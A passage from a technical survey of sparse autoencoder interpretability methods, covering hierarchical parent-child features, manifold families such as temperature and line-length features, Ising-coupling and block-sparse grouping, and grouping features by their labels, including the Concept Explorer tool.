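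Muchane and colleagues build the links between parents and children into the architecture. Each top-level feature has its own small dictionary of 16 or 64 children, which runs only when the parent fires and contributes at most one child. In Gemma 2 2B, a parent for marriage has children for divorce and engagement. The design needs little compute because only 32 of the small dictionaries run on any token, however many exist. It reconstructed activations better than an ordinary dictionary with the same number of top-level features, and had less absorption and fewer duplicate features for different languages. Between the eight strongest features at the end of an English sentence and the eight strongest at the end of its French translation, an average of 8.4 out of a possible 16 differed, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary dictionary.

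In Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, the levels are separate dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 features, trained together. Every 5,000 steps, each feature picks the most similar feature in the next smaller dictionary as its parent, except for the 20% with the weakest matches, which have no parent. An extra loss pushes each parent's contribution toward the sum of its children's:

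$$\Big\| f_p(x)\, d_p - \sum_{c} f_c(x)\, d_c \Big\|^2$$

One tree starts with science, technology and research, narrows to scientific disciplines, and ends with separate features for the word "science" and for names such as "biology". The children in this tree replace their parent at a finer level of detail, whereas the children in Muchane and colleagues' design add to the parent.

The Tree SAE keeps parents and children in one dictionary. A child can fire only if its parent does, and the parents must also reconstruct the activation without their children, which pushes their directions toward the children's concepts. Training periodically moves children that never fire to parents whose inputs still have large reconstruction errors. Cao and colleagues found that far more parent-child pairs passed both of their conditions in the Tree SAE than in Matryoshka or ordinary dictionaries. Siblings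 fired together less than 3% of the time, so they cover different cases. However, the rigid structure leaves the Tree SAE with more dead features than the alternatives, and some of its pairs still fail the reconstruction condition. Because the architecture guarantees perfect coverage, coverage is also no longer evidence that a pair belongs together.

### Children with several parents

All the explicit trees above give each child one parent, which is a poor fit for a concept like "Einstein". Methods that add links after training can easily allow more than one. *CFM* (2026), a study of image models, skips the spanning tree and keeps every link where the parent is active for at least 75% of the child's activity, weighted by the child's strength, so a child can have any number of parents. The weighting ignores the parent's strength, so a weak parent like the time feature could still be linked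 to a political child if the parent fires above the method's activity threshold.

Judging each link separately also tends to collect redundant parents. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, instead judge whole sets of parents. Their adaptive-graph autoencoder gives a child a set of parents only if it passes three tests:

- All the parents are on together in a large enough share of the child's firings.
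- The parents' combined contribution resembles the child's, and does so better than that of smaller or alternative sets.
- Adding the child still reduces the reconstruction error, so it is not a copy of its parents.

The resulting graph guides further training, and the method then rebuilds the graph from the revised dictionary, repeating until both settle down.

Feature 7707, from a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, responds to mentions of the appellant in a lawsuit. It has three parents: 5963 for expressions about appeals courts, 14785 for forms of the word "appeal" (including nonlegal uses), and 3242 for parties to litigation. In about 4.9 million tokens, the child fired 484 times, and all three parents fired with it 442 times (91%). The three parents fired together 448 times, so the child fired in 99% of those cases. In contrast, the child fired in at most 38% of the cases where any one parent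 did. The fit to the child's contribution was 0.55 with all three parents, 0.45 with the best two and 0.25 with the best one.

A tree would have shown only one of this feature's three parents. But the parents almost completely predict when it fires, and its extra contribution to reconstruction was only about 6% of the error that remains when none of the four features is used. Shen and colleagues chose this example for its readable vocabulary. Only 5% of the 30,720 features had several parents, while 18% had one and 65% had no parents or children.

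The second test also implies a different idea of a parent from Cao and colleagues'. A child whose direction is perpendicular to its parents' could never pass it, because the parents' contribution would not resemble the child's. But the pairs Cao and colleagues found are nearly perpendicular, so the two methods may be finding different relations under the same name.

### Recovered trees and trained trees compared

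Shen and colleagues compared methods on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. They tested whether each link held on new text, whether the child added anything to its parents, and whether a language model judged the relation coherent when given the labels but not the method that produced them.

| Method | Coherent, one parent | Coherent, several parents | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive graph | 77% | 75% | 70% |
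| Graph recovered from an ordinary dictionary | 69% | 58% | 41% |
| Luo and colleagues' linked dictionaries | 57% | – | 51% |
| Matryoshka, several parents allowed | 30% | 35% | 25% |
| Tree SAE | 23% | – | 19% |

The first two tests closely resemble the criteria that the adaptive graph uses to choose its links, so the judgments of coherence are the fairest comparison. By that measure, single-parent links recovered from an ordinary dictionary score within eight points of the best method and above every other trained hierarchy. The Tree SAE ranks last here but first in its own paper, which used a different model and a test based on the Tree SAE's own conditions, so neither ranking is conclusive about how good the architecture is.

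*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), an outside evaluation of six kinds of autoencoder on image data, reached a similar conclusion about ordinary dictionaries. For five of the six, it inferred parent-child links from the features' firing, with a coverage threshold of 0.9. The ordinary dictionary gave a usable graph, with children that were more specific than their parents and similar to each other. The sixth autoencoder, Muchane and colleagues' design, has links fixed in advance. Its firing was consistent, but its children were rarely more specific than their parents. In the version tested, each of the 361 parents had exactly 16 children, whether or not its concept had 16 kinds, so the result may not carry over to the much larger language dictionaries.

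Most of the graphs had only two levels. A Matryoshka variant that varies the number of active features produced a deeper family, running from birds to chickens to roosters, hens and eggs, and also grouped angels with the birds. Matching pursuit, the design proposed in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, picks features one at a time to explain what the earlier ones left unexplained. It reconstructed the images best but usually produced no graph, probably because similar features rarely fire together with this method.

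Grandien and colleagues also identified a softer form of absorption, in which the parent stays on but fires more weakly as the child fires more strongly. Coverage cannot detect this effect, and even the trained hierarchies showed it. It matters most for steering, where a parent's strength should reflect how much of the concept is present. It is tolerable for browsing, as long as the links make sense.

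Recovering a tree afterwards therefore remains a reasonable choice for browsing. It works on public dictionaries as they are, and a user can change the threshold in minutes, whereas a trained hierarchy requires a new dictionary for every layer. Training can reduce absorption, so that parents fire when they should. The share of features that end up in a family varies widely. Muchane and colleagues' design gives every feature a place in the hierarchy, and Luo and colleagues' leaves only the weakest 20% of matches without a parent. The designers fixed both shares in advance, so these shares are not evidence that the links make sense. Methods that keep only links above a threshold leave out more features. On image data, the recovered graph included about 35% of the ordinary dictionary's features and 54% of the deeper Matryoshka variant's. The adaptive graph included 35%, and O'Neill and colleagues'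 clean families included 23% to 41%. The thresholds differ too much for a close comparison. A browser built on such links would need another way to show the remaining features.

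## Families that trace a continuous quantity

In some families, each feature covers a different part of the same scale, so there is no parent feature that is more general than the rest. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an article by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. One feature is labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Both labels fit, but neither describes temperature as a quantity, and someone who read them separately might not think to look for features covering mild weather.

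The features in these families cover parts of a manifold, a curved, low-dimensional shape along which the model represents a quantity. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, traced the temperature manifold with 150 prompts of the form "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside". The activations at the end of the prompts lay in order along a curve. To test whether the model uses this curve, the researchers added ", which is" to a prompt from the middle of the range and moved its activation along the curve in small steps. The probabilities of seven possible next words, from "freezing" to "burning", changed smoothly as the activation moved.

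The most detailed case so far is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has no image of the page, so it has to track the number of characters. In a dictionary of 10 million features, ten respond to the number of characters since the last line break. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. For most character counts, two features fire at once.

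The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance. Together, the ten features reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks near their decoder directions. When the researchers removed the six dimensions from an early layer, the model got much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly changed otherwise. Replacing the count in those dimensions with a different one changed whether the model broke the line.

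Gurnee and colleagues call the work of tracking many small features and their interactions a "complexity tax". Describing the curve reduces this work, but they needed the features to find the curve. They had first tried to study the behavior without the features and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly.

### Compact capture, shattering and dilution

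Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a manifold. In compact capture, the same small group of features fires at every point, and their relative strengths give the position. In shattering, each feature fires only on its own stretch of the manifold, so one feature replaces another as the position changes. In dilution, several features fire at each point and the set changes gradually, but no small group accounts for the whole manifold. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, in which features with limited ranges jointly cover the manifold.

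| | Size of the family | Features firing at one point | Links between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | About the number of dimensions the shape occupies | Nearly all | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Much larger | One or a few | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Much larger | Several, in overlapping sets | Mixed |

To find out when each occurs, the researchers built artificial data from known shapes. They placed 48 shapes of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes. They trained dictionaries of 512 features that kept between 3 and 25 features per data point. They then measured how well they could rebuild each shape from about as many features as it has dimensions.

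The dictionary captured shapes most compactly when it kept about four features active per data point. With fewer, unrelated shapes had to share features. With more, redundant features fired at each point and became less specific.

The researchers trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and repeated the measurement for temperature, age, color, years and other known manifolds. These real dictionaries were diluted, since adding features kept improving the reconstruction even when the number of features was well above the number of dimensions each shape occupies. The members of a diluted family can also track different aspects of the quantity. In most of the dictionaries, some features for years fired on every tenth year, tracking the last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

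### Why training can favor many features

Engels and colleagues, and later Dalili and Mahdavi, explained why a penalty on firing rewards extra features on a single circle. Michaud and colleagues ask what happens when that circle competes with everything else the dictionary could represent. They treat training as dividing a budget of $N$ features among concepts to minimize

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

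where $p_i$ is how often concept $i$ occurs, $n_i$ is the number of features it gets, and $L_i$ is the loss on it with that many features. A concept that is either present or absent needs one feature and gains nothing from a second. A curve may keep gaining a little from each new tile. In their toy experiment, a circle could use dozens of features before the loss stopped falling.

These small gains matter when the curve is common. Suppose a rare concept occurs on one token in a million, and giving it a feature would cut the loss there by 0.9. For a curve that occurs on a tenth of all tokens, one more tile gives the same total gain if it cuts the loss on each of those tokens by 0.000009. If the tile cuts the loss by more than that, training would add it and leave the rare concept out.

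How bad this gets depends on two rates. Michaud and colleagues assume that the $i$-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a curve falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the dictionary. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

The firing frequencies of features in two Gemma Scope dictionaries suggest that $\alpha$ is very roughly between 0.5 and 0.7. $\beta$ was about 0.05 for artificial hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a dictionary ten times larger would capture only about five times as many concepts.

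But hollow spheres are probably the wrong model. For artificial shapes more like GPT-2's calendar cones, the loss stopped improving at about two features per dimension. Because firing strengths cannot be negative, a dictionary needs two features per dimension, one for each end of the axis, and no more.

Decoder directions in real dictionaries also show little sign of runaway tiling, which would leave many features nearly parallel to a neighbor. Few features were that close to a neighbor in Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, though some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 features with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbor. Michaud and colleagues examined one of these dictionaries and found that all of those neighbors were dead. The dilution in Llama therefore looks more like moderate redundancy than the collapse in their simulation.

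### Grouping by direct links

Counting co-activation can miss a diluted or shattered family, as it can miss split features, because members such as those for cold weather and extreme heat rarely fire together. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for pairs whose firing is linked in either direction, using the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. Their method has five steps:

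1. Run text through the model and record only whether each feature fires, with $s_i = 1$ for on and $s_i = -1$ for off.
2. Fit a model of the probability of each complete pattern of firing:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

3. Read the table of couplings $J_{ij}$. A positive coupling means that two features tend to fire together, a negative one means that they tend to exclude each other, and zero means that neither tells anything about the other once the rest of the dictionary is known.
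4. Drop the signs and run Louvain community detection on the sizes of the couplings.
5. Apply PCA to the firing strengths in each group. If a few components capture most of the variation and the rest add little, the group may trace a low-dimensional shape.

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often a feature fires overall, so a feature that fires almost everywhere gets a large $h_i$ and only weak couplings. Fitting the model exactly would mean summing over every possible pattern of firing, which is impossible for thousands of features. The researchers instead chose the values that best predict each feature from all the others:

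$$\Pr(s_i = 1 \mid \text{the rest}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-2(h_i + \sum_j J_{ij} s_j)\big)}$$

Every prediction uses the whole dictionary, so the coupling between two features excludes co-occurrence that other features explain. For example, features for snow and wind speed might often fire together only because weather forecasts mention both. If a third feature marks forecasts, it can account for this overlap, and the coupling between the first two shrinks.

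Couplings also register exclusion much better than phi does. For two features considered alone, the coupling is

$$J = \frac{1}{4} \ln \frac{n_{AB}\, n_0}{(n_A - n_{AB})(n_B - n_{AB})}$$

with the same counts as in the co-activation formulas. Take two features that each fire on 10,000 of a million tokens:

| Tokens on which both fire | Phi coefficient | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.49 | 1.32 |
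| 100 (chance) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.01 | −0.98 |

The pair of features that exclude each other is coupled almost as strongly as the pair that often fires together. Step 4 drops the signs of the couplings so that both kinds of link can group features into a family. Keeping only the positive links would find families with compact capture, miss shattered ones, and split diluted ones.

This approach can wrongly group features that exclude each other for trivial reasons. A feature for the word "Tuesday" and one for the word "seven" never fire on the same token, because a token cannot be both words. Step 5 has to filter out these groups. The method also needs a lot of text, because in a small sample two rare features may, by chance, never fire on the same token.

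Comparing feature directions is not a reliable way to find these families. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealized encoder achieves compact capture if the reconstruction error is low, $k$ features span the shape's $k$ dimensions, and every pair of directions in the dictionary has a cosine below $1/(2k-1)$. For a three-dimensional shape, that limit is 0.2, so a graph with a cosine cutoff of 0.5 would have no links within the family. Under tiling, features for distant stretches of a curve need not have similar directions either. This would explain why cosine similarity missed the known color, weekday and temperature groups.

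### What the couplings recovered

On the artificial data, the couplings formed separate blocks that matched the true shapes. The blocks were cleanest when the dictionary kept about 8 to 16 features active per data point, more than the four that worked best for compact capture. With fewer active features, shapes shared features and their blocks blurred together, while too many caused the blocks to break up. Reconstructing the data from one group at a time produced recognizable circles, spheres and other shapes, so the method works even when no small set of features captures a shape.

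The researchers tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with a dictionary of 32,768 features, an average of 64 of which were active per token. The method found groups for temperature, color and political bias, which they already knew to be manifolds. It also found one they had not looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. These four groups show that the method can find real scales that nobody specified in advance, but they don't show what share of its groups are real.

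An independent test better shows how well grouping after training works. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) made artificial data from 128 shapes, half straight lines and half curved. They measured how much of each shape's variance a method recovered, where 1 is perfect. In one dataset the shapes occurred independently, and in the other some tended to occur together. The last row of the table is for a dictionary that learns groups during training.

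| Method | Independent shapes | Correlated shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Features grouped by one firing-based method (ValuePCA) | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Features grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Groups learned in training | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Partial correlation, like the Ising coupling, discounts links that other features explain, and it held up much better than ValuePCA when shapes occurred together. Such correlations are common in real text, so this result supports the reasoning behind the couplings. However, Jerpelea and Ananthram had little success with Ising-style coupling analysis on dictionaries for image models.

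Bhalla and colleagues also have doubts about grouping features after training, which they call "a workaround, not a solution". Many features respond to several stretches of a shape or to more than one shape, which muddles the firing statistics, and the groups can only be as good as the features' tiling of the shape. Goodfire, where most of them work, also doubts that grouping after training is the most efficient way to find manifolds and is developing new architectures for finding them.

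### Learning groups during training

One such architecture is the block-sparse featurizer, from Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*. It divides the dictionary into blocks of a few directions each, and a whole block switches on or off together:

$$x \approx \sum_{g \in S} D_g\, z_g$$

Here $D_g$ holds the directions of block $g$, $z_g$ is a short list of coordinates, and $S$ is the set of active blocks. In two of the three versions, $S$ contains the $k$ blocks with the largest norms $\|z_g\|$. The third version shrinks every $z_g$ and drops the blocks whose $z_g$ reaches zero. No version penalizes using several directions inside an active block, and the coordinates can be negative, so a block can represent a circle without using a separate direction for each part of it.

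An active block's length $\|z_g\|$ shows how strongly the concept is present, as an ordinary feature's strength does, and its coordinates show where on the shape the input lies. The individual directions inside a block are arbitrary, since rotating them changes nothing, so Fel and colleagues apply PCA to the block's output and read the position from the result.

On artificial mixtures of known shapes, the three versions recovered 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, close to the maximum of 99%. An ordinary dictionary recovered about 53%, but a single direction in such a dictionary cannot rebuild a circle regardless of training. The gap of 0.12 to 0.18 between learned groups and partial correlation in the table above is therefore a fairer measure of the advantage.

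Fel and colleagues then trained the design on DINOv3, an image model from Meta, and measured how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, and single directions needed more bits at every dictionary size they tried. Much of the reduction comes from having fewer active units to identify. Specifying which 10 of 4,000 blocks are active takes about 98 bits, while specifying which 30 of 12,000 features are active takes about 299. Even when blocks could use up to 16 dimensions, they used only about three on average.

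Some blocks closely followed a continuous quantity. Earlier researchers had found that InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has many neurons that each respond to curves at a narrow range of angles. SAE features split up the angles the same way, but a single block covered the full circle. The researchers also rendered twelve objects under an artificial sun that moved around them. The strength of one DINOv3 block followed the amount of sunlight at every height of the sun, whatever the object.

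Learned blocks still split shapes. In Jerpelea and Ananthram's artificial data, a split shape nearly always ended up in two blocks that held nearly perpendicular parts of it, so comparing directions would not reunite them. Changing the number of blocks did not help, and allowing more active blocks made the splitting worse. Their remedy lets only one of a group of overlapping blocks fire on a given input, and a block that is repeatedly selected eventually represents the whole shape. On the correlated data, this raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. In real image models, they found most concepts split among several blocks.

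Blocks can also merge unrelated concepts. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three separate straight-line features in one block. In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) measured how coherent blocks are on photographs. They had a language model judge whether pairs of image regions that strongly activate a block share a specific meaning. For a block-sparse featurizer whose training loss included object labels, 67.9% of pairs were judged to do so. The figure rose to 93.4% when the researchers also used the labels to set the blocks' starting directions and adjusted the weight of the label losses during training. This method requires people to have already named and outlined the objects, so it is less suited to finding unexpected quantities.

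Nearly all of this evidence comes from images, and Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would fit language poorly if applied directly. The main test on language models is of Dalili and Mahdavi's autoencoder, which lets groups have different numbers of dimensions. It had less absorption than ordinary dictionaries in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also found a ring of months, which is encouraging for calendar terms but does not show that most concepts in language fit in blocks.

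### Describing an axis and its order

A summary of a family that traces a continuous quantity should give the quantity, its two ends (or state that it loops, as weekdays do), and the order of the members along it. "Temperature" would be an accurate name for the Llama family, but it would not show how the cold and heat features differ or what lies between them. For the ten features in Haiku, the summary could read: "Ten features, in order, cover 1 to 150 characters since the last line break. Their ranges overlap and widen at higher counts."

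Feature labels alone may not contain enough information to summarize a family that traces a continuous quantity. A labeling model usually receives passages where one feature fires strongly, and these come from a single stretch of the scale. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for Haiku's counting features in public dictionaries and found similar ones in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. One Llama feature fired most strongly about 62 characters into the line. Among the 20 features that varied most with position, the peaks covered almost the whole range from 0 to 149 characters. The automatic labels often sounded plausible but missed the features' role in tracking position.

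T-Tech identified that role by plotting each feature's average strength against the character count. The same kind of plot would show how to order the features in a summary, provided that someone has already guessed the quantity. It would also show when a simple order is wrong, as with the features that fire on one year in each decade.

A description of the axis may also hold across dictionaries whose features differ. Bhalla and colleagues compared dictionaries of different designs and found that individual features matched poorly, but on inputs from a known manifold, the dictionaries represented positions in very similar ways. This is some of the first evidence that a family can be more stable than its members, though only for manifolds chosen in advance.

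Some ordered quantities don't form a clean axis. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and one Qwen3 model. When the token alone determined the value, they found a single curve with features tiling it. Quantities that depend on other positions or on meaning gave higher-dimensional or incoherent shapes. Character count is an exception, because it traces a curve even though the model has to add up the lengths of many tokens to get it. The kind of quantity therefore doesn't reliably predict the shape, and whoever writes the summary should check that the features' peaks follow one another along the scale before describing the family as an axis.

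## Grouping features by the meaning of their labels

Llama's features for cold weather and extreme heat rarely fire together, but anyone who reads their labels can see that both concern temperature. Grouping by label uses this information in three steps:

1. A language model labels each feature.
2. A text-embedding model turns each label into a vector. These models learn to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, so "dogs" should land closer to "pets" than to "tax law".
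3. A clustering algorithm groups the vectors. Any algorithm that works on decoder directions will work here too.

The groups are usually easy to read because the clustering works on plain-language descriptions. The method needs only the dictionary's labels, not its weights. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, reused 61,521 existing labels for a Llama 3.3 70B dictionary. A user could give a phrase such as "tone" to select every feature with a similar label, in effect making a family on request, and then cluster documents using only those features.

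Labels also make it easy to group features from different layers. Each layer arranges its activations differently, so decoder directions from distant layers are hard to compare. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, matched features across layers of Gemma 2 2B by cosine similarity, then had a language model compare the labels in each pair. The model judged the labels similar in 20% of pairs for layers 12 and 13, but only 10% for layers 12 and 25. In GPT-2, the figures were 66% for neighboring layers and 20% for layers 5 and 11.

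### When the labels are wrong

Grouping features by label assumes that the labels are right. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that GPT-5 labeled as third-person verbs ending in "-s". A sentence written to fit that label did not activate the feature, but a sentence about films with "Hates" in their titles activated it at more than four times the highest previously recorded strength. Clustering by label would put this feature with grammar features, far from any features for film titles.

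Such errors are common. One of the study's tests measures whether text written to fit a label makes the feature fire. On two layers of Gemma 2 9B, GPT-5's labels scored 39% and 49%, while the default labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, scored 21% and 28%.

Vague labels cause a different problem by grouping unrelated features together. One Llama feature responds to HTML and CSS, and another to code that fills and restructures databases. Their default labels are "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". The features' directions are far apart, but a text-embedding model would probably put their labels close together.

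He and colleagues measured how often features with distant directions had very similar labels among 2,000 Llama features. The rate was 15.9% with the default labels, which GPT-4o mini wrote, and 6.7% with labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The features were the same in both cases, so label-based families depend partly on which model wrote the labels.

The researchers' own labeling model reduced the rate to 3.7%, but it takes the decoder direction as input, so its labels should match the decoder directions more closely than labels written from text alone. Similar labels on distant features are not always a mistake. For example, the parents and children in Tree SAE have closely related meanings but nearly perpendicular directions.

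In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) ranked features by their share of the total firing strength on each input, averaged over inputs. Across hundreds of dictionaries, the features with the largest shares tended to be harder to interpret. Their labels may therefore be less reliable, which would make grouping by label more likely to misplace features that contribute a lot to the reconstruction than features that contribute little.

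### Concept Explorer

Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, built Concept Explorer, a browsing tool based on label embeddings. They demonstrated it on 36,864 features from layer 27 of SmolLM2, a small open language model. They ran 1.7 million sentences through the model and kept the 16 passages that activated each feature most strongly. GPT-5 mini wrote a label for each feature from its passages, and the embedding model nomic-embed-text-v1.5 turned each label into a vector. After that, the tool needs only the labels, their vectors, the passages and the feature numbers.

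A single map of 36,864 points is too crowded to read, so the tool uses HUMAP, a hierarchical version of UMAP. It builds a series of levels, each with fewer features than the one below:

1. Link each feature to its nearest neighbors by label embedding, with a strength $p_{ij}$ for each link.
2. Turn the strengths into probabilities of stepping from one feature to another:

$$T_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij}}{\sum_m p_{im}}$$

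3. Take many random walks through the graph. The features that the walks visit most often become landmarks, and only landmarks appear on the next level up.
4. Record the neighborhood of each landmark in a matrix $R$, and compute the distances between landmarks from how much their neighborhoods overlap:

$$S = 1 - \frac{R^\top R}{\max(R^\top R)}$$

5. Draw the landmarks in two dimensions, then repeat the process to make a coarser level.

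Each landmark has a region of influence, the set of features it represents on the level below. *HUMAP* (2021), which introduced the method, assigns a feature to a neighboring landmark or to the landmark of a neighbor that already has one. If neither exists, the algorithm searches outward through the graph until it reaches a landmark. Unlike HDBSCAN, this procedure has no noise class, so even an isolated feature is assigned to a region.

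A user starts with the landmarks on a coarse level, selects one or more, and redraws the features in their regions. The user also chooses each group's boundaries and name. In the demonstration, the researchers assigned the categories by hand.

Concept Explorer is meant to help users find both the main concepts in a dictionary and the rarest ones. Circle size shows how large each landmark's region is, and small or isolated regions suggest rare concepts. These signals depend on how many features have similar labels, not on how often the features fire. A rare concept will look common if the dictionary splits it into 50 features. A feature that hardly ever fires will also look common if it is labeled "sentence-final periods", and a badly mislabeled feature may look rare.

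One group in the demonstration covers punctuation. Feature 12378 responds to periods at the ends of sentences, while 22970 responds to a wider range of sentence boundaries and to small words such as "to" and "even". The researchers also found a feature for dashes and list markers by looking inside a small region. They suggest that clustering the whole dictionary at once could miss features like this.

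The punctuation group also shows the limits of the labels. The paper prints 17 of the group's labels, and at least four amount to little more than "sentence-final period". These features may each respond to periods in a different context, the case that Bricken and colleagues described. The labels are enough to group these features, but a reader would have to go back to the passages to see how they differ.

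Another landmark, for markers and symbols, has 20 features in its region. Redrawing the region separated programming tokens and symbols, placeholder markers and Java annotations, and list separators.

These examples are a use case, and Marcílio-Jr and Eler report no measured comparison. They did not test whether people find more with Concept Explorer than with a search box or a plain list, or whether its groups are more coherent than those from another method.

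### Brackets from the labeling prompt

Part of the marker group may come from the labeling prompt. The researchers put double angle brackets around the tokens on which a feature fired and asked GPT-5 mini to take the bracketed tokens into account. They did not tell it to leave the brackets out of the description.

The paper's appendix lists 21 features under "Markers", and 16 of their labels describe double angle brackets. One describes a feature that responds to bracketed tokens "regardless of the token's lexical class or meaning". Another describes a placeholder that hides the periods in web addresses, and gives an address with brackets around the period. The original text probably had an ordinary address, and the feature probably fires on the period. If so, it belongs with features for punctuation or web addresses.

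This explanation is inferred from the published prompt and labels. Web text contains double angle brackets, so some of the features may really respond to them. Other labels in the group describe ordinary code, such as an opening curly brace or the value after "return" in Python. The paper presents the placeholder markers as one of the concepts the tool discovered.

If the inference is right, the 16 features may have little in common except that GPT-5 mini found no better pattern in their passages. Embedding the labels would then make one repeated labeling error look like a coherent family. The problem also affects the programming group, where at least three labels mention the brackets.

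Other researchers' prompts guard against this mistake. The labeling prompt in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same brackets but tells the model not to mention them. Jiang and colleagues' prompt for summarizing features explained that the brackets only show where a feature fired.

Two checks could settle the question for SmolLM2. One is to relabel the 16 features using a different marker, such as asterisks, and see whether the new labels describe asterisks. The other is to run the original sentences through the model with and without real brackets and compare how strongly the features fire.

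### Asking a language model to form the groups

Researchers can also give the features to a language model and ask it to sort them, instead of embedding the labels. Yan and colleagues did this with their Diplomacy features. Cao, Do and Thai published a detailed prompt for this, which lists each feature's number, text on which the feature fired, and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. The model must label each feature in one sentence, then group features with similar concepts, grammatical roles or meanings.

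The prompt requires an exact number of groups, with every feature in exactly one of them. These rules stop the model from skipping features, but they also force it to assign features that don't fit any group.

The researchers tested this approach on circuits, which are diagrams of the features that contributed to a model's answer. Grouping similar features into supernodes makes a circuit easier to read. They compared the language model's groups with groups based on decoder directions and on their own measure, which uses optimal transport. That measure represents each feature by the contexts on which it fires most strongly, and gives more weight to stronger firings. The distance between features $i$ and $j$ is the least work needed to move one set of weighted contexts onto the other:

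$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, C_{pq}$$

Here $C_{pq}$ is the distance between context $p$ of the first feature and context $q$ of the second, and $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved between them. For circuits, each context is represented by the model's activations from all layers at that token, so features from different layers are comparable. Two features can be close even if they never fire on the same token, as long as they fire in similar contexts.

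To score a supernode, a second language model described it from three of its features. It then had to pick out three other members from a mixture with three outsiders, so guessing would give about 50%. The averages over 200 circuits were:

| Basis for grouping | Gemma 2 2B, 50 features | GPT-2, 50 features | Gemma 2 2B, 200 features | GPT-2, 200 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 60.5% | 68.8% | 64.0% | 73.7% |
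| Language model | 58.2% | 65.4% | – | – |
| Distance between decoder vectors | 54.9% | 55.7% | 62.0% | 72.0% |
| Cosine of decoder directions | 51.9% | 69.0% | 55.2% | 71.8% |

The language model did better than cosine similarity on Gemma and slightly worse on GPT-2. The test should favor the language model, since it's easier for a group to score well if a language model can describe it. Even so, the language model scored only eight points above guessing on Gemma.

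The language model has no results for 200 features because the larger circuits did not fit in its context window. Giving it only labels would save space, but not enough to fit a whole dictionary. At 50 tokens each, Concept Explorer's labels would come to about 1.8 million tokens, so a pipeline would probably have to sort them in batches.

Processing features in batches separates features that belong together. If a pipeline splits 36,864 features at random into batches of 500, two related features have only a 1.4% chance of being in the same batch. A later step therefore has to merge groups from different batches, usually by comparing their names, and an overly broad name can cause unrelated groups to be merged. The pipeline could instead keep a running list of groups across batches, but then the features it reads first would shape the categories for the rest.

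In a similar task, the order of the input affected what a language model found. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They gave the collection to the model in ten different orders and asked for surprising correlations. Even at temperature zero, it found the planted combinations in some orders and missed them in others. Grouping a long list of feature labels could also depend on their order. Researchers can check by shuffling the features, repeating the grouping and computing the adjusted Rand index between the results.

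### How label groups compare with the others

Label-based and direction-based groups should agree when features with similar triggers also have similar effects. *Llama Scope* (2024) started from a feature for events harmful to humanity and collected its nearest neighbors by direction from three dictionaries. All 36 features in the set were about wars, pandemics, disasters and similar events, so grouping by label would probably have put them together too.

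Grouping by label and grouping by direction should disagree when features share a form but not a meaning. Accurate labels would separate the different senses of "points" that grouping by direction put together in GPT-2. Grouping by label would also separate Llama's line-position features, because the automatic labels did not capture their shared role.

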